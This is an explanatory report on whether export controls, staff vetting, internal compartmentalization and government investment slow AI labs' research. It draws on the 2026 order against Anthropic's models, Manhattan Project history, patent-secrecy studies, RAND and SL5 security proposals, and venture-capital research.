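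The labs don't publish their staff's nationalities. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 the government approved 219 workers for Anthropic under the H-1B programme, which covers skilled foreigners in specialised jobs. That number leaves out people on other visas and staff in foreign offices, and some of the 219 may have left or become permanent residents.

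### A team of ten

Suppose a research team has ten members, and four of them can't get a clearance. The other six can do the classified work, but they form only 15 of the team's 45 possible pairs of colleagues. The other two-thirds of the pairs can't discuss the work, because at least one of the two people isn't cleared.

Export rules might divide the same team less severely if, for example, one of the four is a permanent resident, another is British, the other two are Chinese, and the technology falls under an exception for British citizens.

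| Rule | People who can do the work | Pairs who can discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 45 |
| Export control, with the exception | 8 | 28 |
| Export control, without the exception | 7 | 21 |
| Classification | 6 | 15 |

The proportion is similar in larger groups. If 600 of a lab's 1,000 researchers had clearances, about 36% of pairs could discuss classified work. The small team would have fewer than 15 such pairs if its six cleared members did not all have access to the same compartments.

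Counting pairs is a crude measure because most colleagues in a large lab rarely need to talk to each other. If the four excluded people work on something else, the team loses little. But if one of them built the system that trains the models, the other six can't ask the person who knows it best, or can ask only in terms so general that the answer may not help.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations. NDTV reported that Amazon researchers then found what they considered a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which they thought could let users get help finding software weaknesses.

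At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter expressly included deemed exports, according to the text NewsTimes reproduced from Bloomberg in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026).

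Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order also covered its own foreign employees. The company argued that the method that worried officials had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials complained Anthropic had failed to take the concerns seriously.

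News reports generally described the ban as covering everyone without American citizenship. But Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which under the export rules would not cover Anthropic employees who were permanent residents. Anthropic had only hours to comply and risked criminal penalties, so it might reasonably have kept them away from the models as well.

The order was an export control, not a condition of an investment or a contract. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on military intelligence users. The law firm called it unprecedented to require a licence for foreigners of every nationality on those grounds. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use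 of software generally wasn't one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global reported. That helps explain how the government could act within three days of the models' release.

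On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 was still controlled, so for four days Anthropic's foreign researchers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not the version built for the public. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

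### What the order cost in research time

Almost a week after the letter, many Anthropic employees still didn't know why the government had sent it. NDTV, drawing on The New York Times, reported that managers had changed their explanation several times. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Another asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" Staff also worried about the company's plan to sell shares to the public.

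Other labs took the order as a warning. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to a report by The Information retold in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, but they dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

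No one has publicly measured how much research time Anthropic lost. The loss depends on what its foreign staff had to stop doing. Suppose 30% of a lab's researchers are foreign persons, and its newest model makes each of them 10% more productive than the previous one did. If they lose access to that model for 14 days but otherwise keep working, each loses the equivalent of 1.4 days' work, or less than half a day when averaged across all the lab's researchers.

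If they also have to stop working on the model and its successor, each could lose all 14 days. The average loss would then be 4.2 days, plus the time American colleagues spent waiting for their results. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* took this wider view, reporting that the directive had banned foreign researchers from developing the most advanced models. Mayer Brown thought it possible that the rules could reach foreign employees who build or maintain AI systems, but also possible that officials were concerned only with the models' ability to attack computers.

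Neither estimate includes the senior technical staff whom Anthropic sent to meetings in Washington, or the people who dealt with customers. Either way, the restriction on Mythos 5 probably did little harm to development because it lasted only two weeks. A permanent rule would be far more damaging. A lab could still apply for licences or rely on its American staff, but it would have to rebuild many of its teams. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, goes too far in suggesting that such a rule might make developing frontier models illegal because so many foreigners work on them at every major lab.

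The order could also make it harder for Anthropic to keep and hire staff. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. No figures yet show whether they did. A researcher choosing between job offers might reasonably worry about being locked out of a project overnight, even if the last lockout was short.

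Visas also give the government power over the same people. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reported. The IPO filing also mentioned unfavourable treatment in security clearances, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). Companies list many risks that never happen, and the filing described no visa case.

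The cost of visas has been less of an obstacle so far. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, courts have blocked the $100,000 fee the Trump administration introduced for some H-1B applications, but the government has appealed and proposed another fee of $103,265. A leading lab could probably afford both fees for a researcher it badly wanted, but it could do much less about a refusal or a long delay.

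### Staff who object to military work

Some people who could get a clearance don't want to do classified work. If one of the six eligible members of the team of ten refuses, the remaining five form ten pairs.

Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human control. More than 30 also signed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The signatories were a small share of the two companies' workforces, and they asked for limits on military use, not an end to all government work.

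OpenAI's managers told staff that they would have little say once the military had a model. At a company meeting in March, Sam Altman said that employees might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quoted the remark from a partial transcript seen by CNBC. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned that month over the Pentagon agreement. She objected that the company had announced it before settling the safeguards.

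About 300 London employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, were seeking to join a union in 2025 rather than leave, partly because of the company's military ties. Google had faced a larger protest in 2018, when thousands of employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, but Google's larger loss was the contract, which it let lapse.

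Nobody has published a count of the people who have left AI labs over military work in 2026. The number of people who signed letters is a poor guide, because signing is much easier than giving up a job and unvested shares. Even a few departures could slow a project if they included the person who ran it, but the known cases don't suggest that any lab's pace has changed.

Anthropic lost government customers over its limits on surveillance and weapons, but the same limits may help it hire, since it stresses in its share prospectus that it needs researchers "who share our mission". A lab can also reduce resignations by letting staff choose their projects. This is harder with classified work, because managers can't fully describe a project to someone without clearance, and staff outside it may suspect the worst.

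### What labs can do about it

Companies that handle export-controlled technology have long employed foreign staff under technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may use which technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects these plans to cover management's commitment, physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular internal checks. Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt such plans and also record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a list of opened files would miss controlled information that a model generates.

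The article also proposes graded vetting, in which the depth of the check depends on the harm that a person's access could do.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work without sensitive access | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities | Travel, contacts and financial ties to countries of concern |
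| Copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or switch off its safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, stricter review and continuing checks |

If the plan worked as intended, most foreign researchers would keep working normally, and a small group would face the delays. It would be easiest to run in a lab that already limits who can copy its weights. There are no public figures on how much time such plans take at AI labs. Evidence from defence contractors and chipmakers may not apply well to them, because those companies' engineers don't use the controlled product all day to do their jobs.

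California law complicates thorough vetting at most leading labs, which have their headquarters there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. A company looking for links to a foreign intelligence service would rather not show its findings to the person under investigation.

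About a week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced models, including by helping to vet staff. Officials could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would solve part of the problem under California law, but the lab might have to move a valued researcher without knowing why, and the researcher would have little chance to correct a mistake. Vetting could also be slow if the cases joined the same queue as clearance applications, which already take months.

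Vetting doesn't remove the legal limits. A foreign researcher who passes every check still can't get a clearance. For controlled technology that needs a licence, the lab must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the work until officials decide. Chinese citizens have no general exception like those for partner countries. The rule is even stricter for technical data about weapons, where the government's policy is to deny them licences. Just Security therefore expects labs to exclude them from some weapons tests, but not from the models altogether.

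A lab can't easily avoid these divisions by hiring only Americans. It would lose much of the talent pool and could break federal employment law, which generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents and refugees because of their citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

A government investor could make a technology control plan a condition of its investment, much as the Defense Department required a security plan in the Trilogy deal. That might give a lab clearer rules, but the officials approving the plan could also insist on tighter limits than the export rules require. Even an approved plan would not have protected Anthropic in June, because the order covered every foreign person, however well the company had vetted them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported a warning from Camille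 Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, that such a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" and encourage workarounds that are harder to see. When Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later, he exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees.

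## Does limiting who may talk to whom slow research?

Need-to-know rules and compartments can keep a lab's researchers from discussing their work with each other, even if all of them are American citizens with Top Secret clearances. Governments use compartments for their most sensitive projects, and some AI companies have put similar barriers around their research. There is good historical reason to think these barriers slow research, but no one has published measurements of the delay inside an AI lab.

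### How secrecy costs time

The simplest way that limits on who may talk to whom slow research is by making teams repeat each other's work. Many AI experiments fail, and researchers save time by asking colleagues what they have already tried. If four teams can't compare notes and each spends ten days testing the same bad idea, the lab spends 40 team-days learning what one team could have learned in ten.

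Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a mistake or a shortcut. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled visiting Chicago during the Second World War to learn what each group there was doing for the atomic bomb project. One group had been working on a problem for three months, and solved it in half an hour after he suggested a different approach.

Some advances come from combining two ideas that different people are working on. Suppose a lab has 20 promising methods, which make 190 possible pairs. If it puts five methods in each of four compartments, only 40 of those pairs fall within a single compartment. The other 150 will probably go untested unless someone has access to both methods. Most would be useless, but researchers can't tell in advance which ones.

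Secrecy slows hiring because recruiters can't describe the job. Richard Feynman joined the atomic bomb project after Robert Wilson, a colleague at Princeton, told him about it without permission. Feynman refused, then thought about what would happen if Germany built the bomb first, and was at work by four that afternoon. A recruiter who obeyed the rules would have had a weaker argument. On classified projects, waiting for clearances adds to the delay.

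Finally, managers may have to make decisions without facts they need, as a board's uncleared directors would. People inside a compartment know their own project well but may not know how else the lab could use that project's chips.

Limits on who may talk to whom can also save time, because researchers have fewer meetings and can't be distracted by projects they don't know about. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, made this argument.

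### Groves, Szilard and the months lost

General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he called the compartmentalization of knowledge "the very heart of security". Each person was to know everything needed for the job and nothing more. Groves believed this also made the project more efficient, because people had to "stick to their knitting". He was probably right about many of the people who built and ran the factories, since they could pour concrete or watch a dial without knowing about the bomb.

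Many of the scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the uranium work, thought that compartments had nearly kept the United States from learning that a practical bomb was possible. His *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944) set out the complaints he wanted to raise with Vannevar Bush, a senior official who oversaw American war research.

The main form of uranium can't sustain the explosive chain reaction that a bomb needs, but a rare form called uranium-235 can. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were measuring how uranium atoms split, while Harold Urey was working on how to separate the rare form. From the autumn of 1940, officials stopped the two groups from exchanging views freely. According to Szilard, his group had made the necessary measurements but didn't realise that separated uranium would allow a small bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both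 subjects, worked this out, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

Secrecy may not have been the main cause of this missed combination. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out the idea in Britain by March 1940, months before the American restrictions began, so the Columbia scientists had had time to find it in open conversation. Fermi was also more interested in whether a reactor would work than in bombs. Groves can't be blamed for the restrictions, which came two years before he took charge.

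Szilard also counted the months the project had lost through bad decisions. In 1942 the Army chose the engineering firm Stone and Webster to help build the first plutonium plants. The Chicago scientists thought from the start that the firm couldn't do the job, but officials took four months to agree. A committee then moved a planned experimental reactor from the Chicago area to Tennessee because it expected the full-size reactors to be built there. They were built elsewhere, and Szilard put the delay from the move at five months.

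The choice of cooling system went just as badly. In November 1942, engineers from the chemical company du Pont visited Chicago and heard a detailed account of a helium-cooled reactor. They spent half an hour on two alternatives and ranked water cooling last. By February 1943, du Pont had found the problems with helium that the scientists already knew, and it switched to a water-cooled design that the physicist Eugene Wigner had developed with the help of one engineer.

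Szilard argued that narrow questions could also lead to poor decisions, because "if one knows only what one is told, one does not know enough". If engineers asked only for a safe distance between reactors, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. If they knew how much time and material the extra roads and railways would take, they would recommend a compromise.

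Compartments are less clearly the cause of these delays. The Chicago scientists often knew that a decision was wrong but had no authority to change it. Szilard thought compartments contributed to this problem, because people who couldn't discuss the whole project couldn't agree on joint advice or put it on record. Still, the government could have listened to the scientists more without removing the compartments.

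Szilard was not a neutral witness, since one of the neglected cooling systems was his own. Groves had also kept him under investigation "despite the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Energy Department. Some of the scientists' technical judgments also proved wrong. Szilard gave the water-cooled reactors and one of the main uranium plants no better than even odds of working, but both worked. When the first of those reactors stalled in 1944, it could reach full power only because du Pont had left room for more fuel than Wigner's design required.

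Szilard admitted that he couldn't say which inventions the project would have made without compartmentalization. Nobody else can either, so his memo is better evidence of how secrecy caused delay than of how long the total delay was.

### Open talk at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, allowed much more discussion. The laboratory held a regular colloquium for its scientific staff. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, John Manley, one of Oppenheimer's senior colleagues, described general meetings of about 400 people where staff could learn what was going on and offer ideas. A smaller group still decided policy. Staff could talk fairly openly within Los Alamos, but the laboratory was closed to most of the project's other sites.

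Even at Los Alamos, some staff knew very little. Feynman took charge of a group of young soldiers who used punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would behave. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. He got permission to explain, and said that they then began to invent better methods and to work through the night without supervision. The group had solved three problems in the nine months before the explanation, and it solved nine in the three months after, nine times the earlier rate.

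At the same time, the group got a new leader, worked longer hours and gained more practice with the machines. It also learned to run two or three problems at once by sending sets of coloured cards through the machines in turn. According to the laboratory's own account (LANL), the time for each calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks. Nine problems in three months is one every ten days, so the two accounts are consistent if the group usually had about two problems in progress. In that case, running problems in parallel roughly doubled the output, and faster work on each problem raised it a little more than fourfold.

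It is unclear how much of the ninefold increase came from telling the soldiers the purpose of their work. Feynman credited them with many of the new methods, which they might not have looked for if the numbers had still meant nothing to them. But no similar group got the new leader and the new methods without the explanation, so the ninefold increase is an upper estimate of what the explanation alone did. The increase was also in routine calculation rather than research.

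Feynman also described an error that secrecy had hidden at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which was preparing to purify uranium-235. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They didn't know that a small fraction of that amount, dissolved in water, can start a chain reaction and release enough radiation to kill people nearby.

The Army wanted to keep all information about the bomb at Los Alamos. But Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring its uranium, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. He noticed workers moving uranium solution in large containers and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. When Feynman inspected the plant later, he found boxes of uranium on both sides of a wall between two rooms. An officer told him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics.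 Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules reliably unless they understood them. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain.

Feynman told these stories decades later, and he liked to entertain. But the Oak Ridge case clearly applies to AI labs, where one team might store or test a model in a way that another team knows is dangerous.

Groves's worries about open discussion were justified too. Klaus Fuchs, who worked in the same Los Alamos division as Feynman, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. He knew enough to describe the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Stricter limits on discussion inside the laboratory might have reduced what he could give away.

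### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

Patent records provide broader evidence than the memories of a few physicists. During World War II, the US Patent Office suspended more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, and forbade the inventors to disclose their inventions. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found records of 8,475 of these secrecy orders and studied the 6,353 inventions that had received patents by 1979. He compared them with other patents from the same field and year, including 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

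Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents later received 2.6 more citations on average than similar patents, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look helpful. Gross avoided this problem by using the date when the secrecy ended. The government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months.

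Inventions kept secret for longer were followed by less later work on the same subject. Among organisations and inventors without contracts from the main wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for field and year. By another measure, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. The gap was clearest in inventions filed three or four years after the original patent, then faded as inventors caught up. Gross calls these several lost years a missing generation of follow-on invention.

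Two checks suggest that secrecy was the cause. Gross found no similar pattern for patents that officials had considered keeping secret but left open, or for inventors' citations of their own earlier patents. Inventors still knew about their own work under a secrecy order, so the second result is consistent with a lack of information being the problem. However, the official citation record starts only in 1947, and examiners added most of the citations. The citations therefore show that two inventions were related, but not that one inventor had learned from the other.

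Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Those with a larger share of their inventions under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, though some may have kept inventing without applying for patents. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without wartime research contracts. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

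Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations for organisations with wartime research contracts. These organisations could ask for permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and other approved people, which may have helped their work continue. A lab on a classified project might likewise lose less time if its researchers could talk freely within a large approved group.

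Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and his co-authors compared patents under the law's secrecy orders with similar patents that stayed open, and they too found less follow-on invention where an order was in force. Gross describes their study as part of the case for disclosing inventions through patents. Between 2005 and 2015, the government issued 1,171 secrecy orders for 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

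Neither study measured barriers between teams inside a company. A patent order stops an inventor from telling the outside world about an invention. AI labs already hide many of their best methods from each other, and conversations within each lab have partly replaced open publication. Barriers between teams would restrict those conversations too, so they could harm research more than the patent orders did. They could also harm it less, because managers can still move people and information between teams when they need to.

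### What AI labs already restrict

OpenAI began to limit internal discussion without any government investor telling it to. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened access to sensitive algorithms and new products, and had sped up this effort after accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, of copying its models. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. The company also kept some technology on computers cut off from the internet.

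There is no public estimate of how much these rules slow research. OpenAI was still the first leading lab to release a model of that kind, in September 2024, so the secrecy can't have slowed its work severely. It might have finished sooner if more of its staff had been able to help.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such barriers could involve. It covers how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. A finished model is a large file that a lab can lock on a few servers, but a good idea may also be in code, documents, messages and many people's heads, and someone can sometimes give it away in a short conversation. The report's plan, which has five levels of protection, therefore centres on compartments.

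They illustrated the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

| Level | Who it should stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Minimal |
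| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | An approved colleague writes a summary without the recipe's details and sends it through a monitored channel | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most spying by leading states | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that could identify a leak | Likely to change how the lab works |
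| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | An office passes on her request, two people write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a physical device | Severe |

These barriers limit the damage from any one failure. At level 1, an attacker who steals one employee's password may be able to read almost everything. At level 5, even a spy on the staff can take only what is in one compartment, and an attacker who wants the rest has to breach each of the other compartments separately.

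Dr Chen gets an answer at every level, but slow replies can hold up her research because each question often depends on the last answer. Suppose a reply takes an hour at level 1 and three working days at level 5. If she needs ten replies, one after another, she will wait ten hours at level 1 and 30 working days at level 5. With waits that long, she may guess instead of asking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no such times, so these figures only illustrate how delays can add up.

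The team expects level 3 to noticeably limit flexibility, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a lab operates. At level 5, researchers in the most sensitive compartments could work in only one of them, could not work remotely, and might live on site. The team considers this especially hard for AI research, because people often have to combine ideas from several areas.

All of these cost estimates are judgements. The team consulted 20 experts, most of them in security and only one listed as an expert in AI research. The experts rated how easily attackers could succeed and how well defences would work, but they didn't measure how quickly researchers finished a project with and without compartments. They broadly agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

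Compartments would also have to cover a lab's own AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another. A lab could give each compartment a separate assistant, but then no assistant could find useful connections between projects in different compartments. As models do more of the research, separating the assistants could slow it as much as limiting conversations between people.

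### A security standard that tries to preserve speed

Another group, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), has tried to design very strong security that researchers could tolerate. They published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which might defeat the most determined spying by the most capable states. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

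Security staff from leading labs helped with the draft, and the group says it took account of competition and the need to keep innovating quickly. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force likewise says it aims to reach Security Level 5 while maintaining productivity and national competitiveness. It also acknowledges that current best practice falls short of that standard, so there is no working example whose speed anyone could measure.

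The draft protects speed mainly by dividing the lab's computers into two areas. The whole research network would have no connection to the outside world. Small enclaves within it would hold the most valuable models and run only tested and approved code. Elsewhere in the network, researchers could try out new code more freely, including experiments that AI models had designed.

This would suit some researchers better than others. People who study what happens inside a model need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work through the enclaves. The draft bans interactive coding there, which would stop them from changing a line, seeing the result and trying again within seconds. Much of that work is safety research, and it might slow down more than work on new training methods. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because large transfers between enclaves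 would have to use physical storage devices.

The rules for buildings could be a bigger obstacle. Every place with access to the research network would have to be inside a secure area, with no wireless devices and at least two authorised people present at all times. Only staff who had passed the most thorough of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort. Unless a lab put most of its researchers through that vetting, many of them would need an escort all day.

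Thiergart and colleagues ask labs for evidence and say that it could change the requirements. Keeping research fast is a goal of the design, but labs would have to test whether the design achieves it.

### When is a slower lab still ahead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks labs should accept some delay. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that American labs were far ahead of China's in algorithms but were protecting them so badly that China could steal nearly everything. He would rather labs extend their lead at 90% of the current speed than lose all of it to theft. One lab acting alone might fall behind its American rivals, so he wanted every lab to accept the same burden.

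His 10% loss of speed is an illustration, not a measurement. His comparison also assumes that thieves would take everything without the new rules and nothing with them. Suppose instead that a lab makes ten important discoveries a year and rivals steal five, so it keeps five to itself. If tighter rules reduce the total to nine, it keeps more than five only if rivals steal fewer than four. Either way, it makes one fewer discovery overall, which matters if it cares more about its own progress than about its lead.

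Theft doesn't always destroy a lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is of limited use without enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Some discoveries also give a lab only a few weeks' advantage before others find the same thing. Putting such a discovery in a compartment could do more harm than good, while a method that would stay unique for years deserves much more protection.

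Whether these limits slow research depends largely on how many people need each secret. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any given breakthrough. If he is right, a lab could restrict those details without disrupting most of its staff. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that research teams often need broad access to training improvements, because many people have to use and refine them.

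The bomb project also offers an example of secrecy protecting a lead. Szilard, who complained about compartments, had earlier urged physicists to stop publishing their work on uranium. Aschenbrenner recounts how Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe got the measurement wrong, and with no published figure to correct it, his colleagues turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner considers this decisive, although the German project also had far less money and staff than the American one.

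Szilard wanted to keep the results from Germany while letting the project's own scientists talk to each other, and these aims were consistent. An AI lab could likewise guard its work closely from outsiders and place few limits on what its own staff tell each other. This would avoid many of the drawbacks of compartmentalization, but it would leave the lab with little defence against an insider spy like Fuchs.

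Labs have commercial reasons to restrict information whether or not a government owns shares in them. OpenAI's rules are an example, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have the first two levels of protection. A government's security condition therefore affects a lab only to the extent that it requires more than the lab would have done anyway.

That difference may depend on who can make exceptions. Under a lab's own rules, a manager who realises that two teams are working on related problems can let them talk the same day. In a classified compartment, the manager would need the government's approval first. If a government investor demanded a security plan but left these decisions to the lab's managers, the plan might cause little delay. If officials had to approve each person, some researchers would probably give up on asking another team for help.

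## Do companies with government investors or customers innovate faster or slower?

Security rules, reviews and reports mostly slow a lab down, but a government can also supply things that save time. Economists who studied government-backed companies in several countries found that the companies tended to do better when the government was one investor among several, gave them data they could reuse, or let them propose what to build. They did worse, or gained little, when the government supplied most of the money or specified the product in detail. None of these studies measured how quickly a leading AI lab improves its models.

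### How government backing helps, and how it gets in the way

Government money speeds a company up if the company couldn't have raised it elsewhere. A start-up with no other offers might use it to double its staff. A leading lab gains less, because private investors already compete to fund it. It may care more about things that investors can't provide. *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs*, an essay in an investment newsletter, describes a swap in which labs give the government shares in exchange for federal land for data centres, faster energy permits, access to the power grid and security clearances. No lab has publicly agreed to such a swap, so any estimate of its effect on speed is a guess.

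Governments also hold data that companies can't easily get, such as health records and satellite images. They can promise to buy a product before it exists, which makes it safer to build a factory or data centre early. Such a promise may have helped MP Materials attract private lenders.

In return for investment or contracts, officials may want a company to create jobs in a particular region or show results before an election, neither of which helps its research. Reports take some staff time, but building a special product for the government probably takes more. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers moves 50 of them to a version of its model for a defence ministry. The other 950 would have to become about 5% more productive to compensate. Extra chips might make them that productive if a shortage was holding them back, but a contract that brought only prestige would not.

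### Government money alongside private money

Venture capital is money invested in young, risky companies in return for shares. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) used international data to compare companies by who had funded them. Companies with both government-sponsored and private investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with government-sponsored investors alone. Markets with more government venture capital also had more venture-backed companies and more funding per company. Public money therefore seems mostly to have added to private money instead of replacing it.

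The companies with mixed funding were also more likely to list on a stock market or find a buyer, which venture investors count as success. Brander and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the extra money.

In an earlier version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010) compared companies by the share of their funding that came from government-sponsored investors. Companies with a moderate government share did better than those with purely private funding, but companies with a large share did worse. The poor results came mostly from investments made when private venture capital was abundant, as it is for leading AI labs today. The good results appeared only where governments supported the venture capital firm without owning it outright.

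Governments choose which companies to back, so a simple comparison may not separate the effect of their money from the effect of their choices. The 2010 version used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in funding unrelated to a company's own promise. Its results suggested that hidden differences between the companies could not explain the findings. That conclusion depends on the method's assumptions, and the 2015 version describes the link between mixed funding and success as an association.

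Results may also vary by country. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that government-backed funds in Canada pushed out private money and gave companies less effective help. A sale or stock market listing is also a loose measure of innovation, because a company can list its shares while its research is slowing down.

### Why some fund managers would rather not have the state

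A government can invest only in companies that will take its money. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested who wants government money in China, where the state is the leading investor in venture capital and private equity. They worked with Zero2IPO, which introduces investors to firms that manage venture capital and private equity funds. In late 2019, managers at 688 of these firms each rated 20 hypothetical investors from 1 to 10.

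The researchers varied each investor's wealth, location and government ties at random, so they could separate a dislike of the government from, say, a liking for rich investors. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

| Investors and raters | Effect of government ties on the rating |
|---|---|
| All investors with government ties, all raters | −0.11 |
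| Ties to the central government | −0.33 |
| Ties to a provincial government | −0.11 |
| Ties to a local government | +0.11, which could be chance |
| All government ties, private raters only | −0.17 |
| All government ties, government-owned raters only | +0.02, which could be chance |

The average dislike of government investors was small compared with the typical rating of about 6.4, but Colonnelli and colleagues calculated that it was equal to giving up nearly $70 million of investment. The best-performing private firms disliked government investors most.

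In 2021 the researchers asked 361 of the same firms about the advantages and drawbacks of government investors. The most common complaint was interference in investment decisions, ahead of uncertain policy and unprofessional staff. The main attraction was better support from local governments, which can grant approvals and tax breaks. That may explain why managers didn't mind local government investment.

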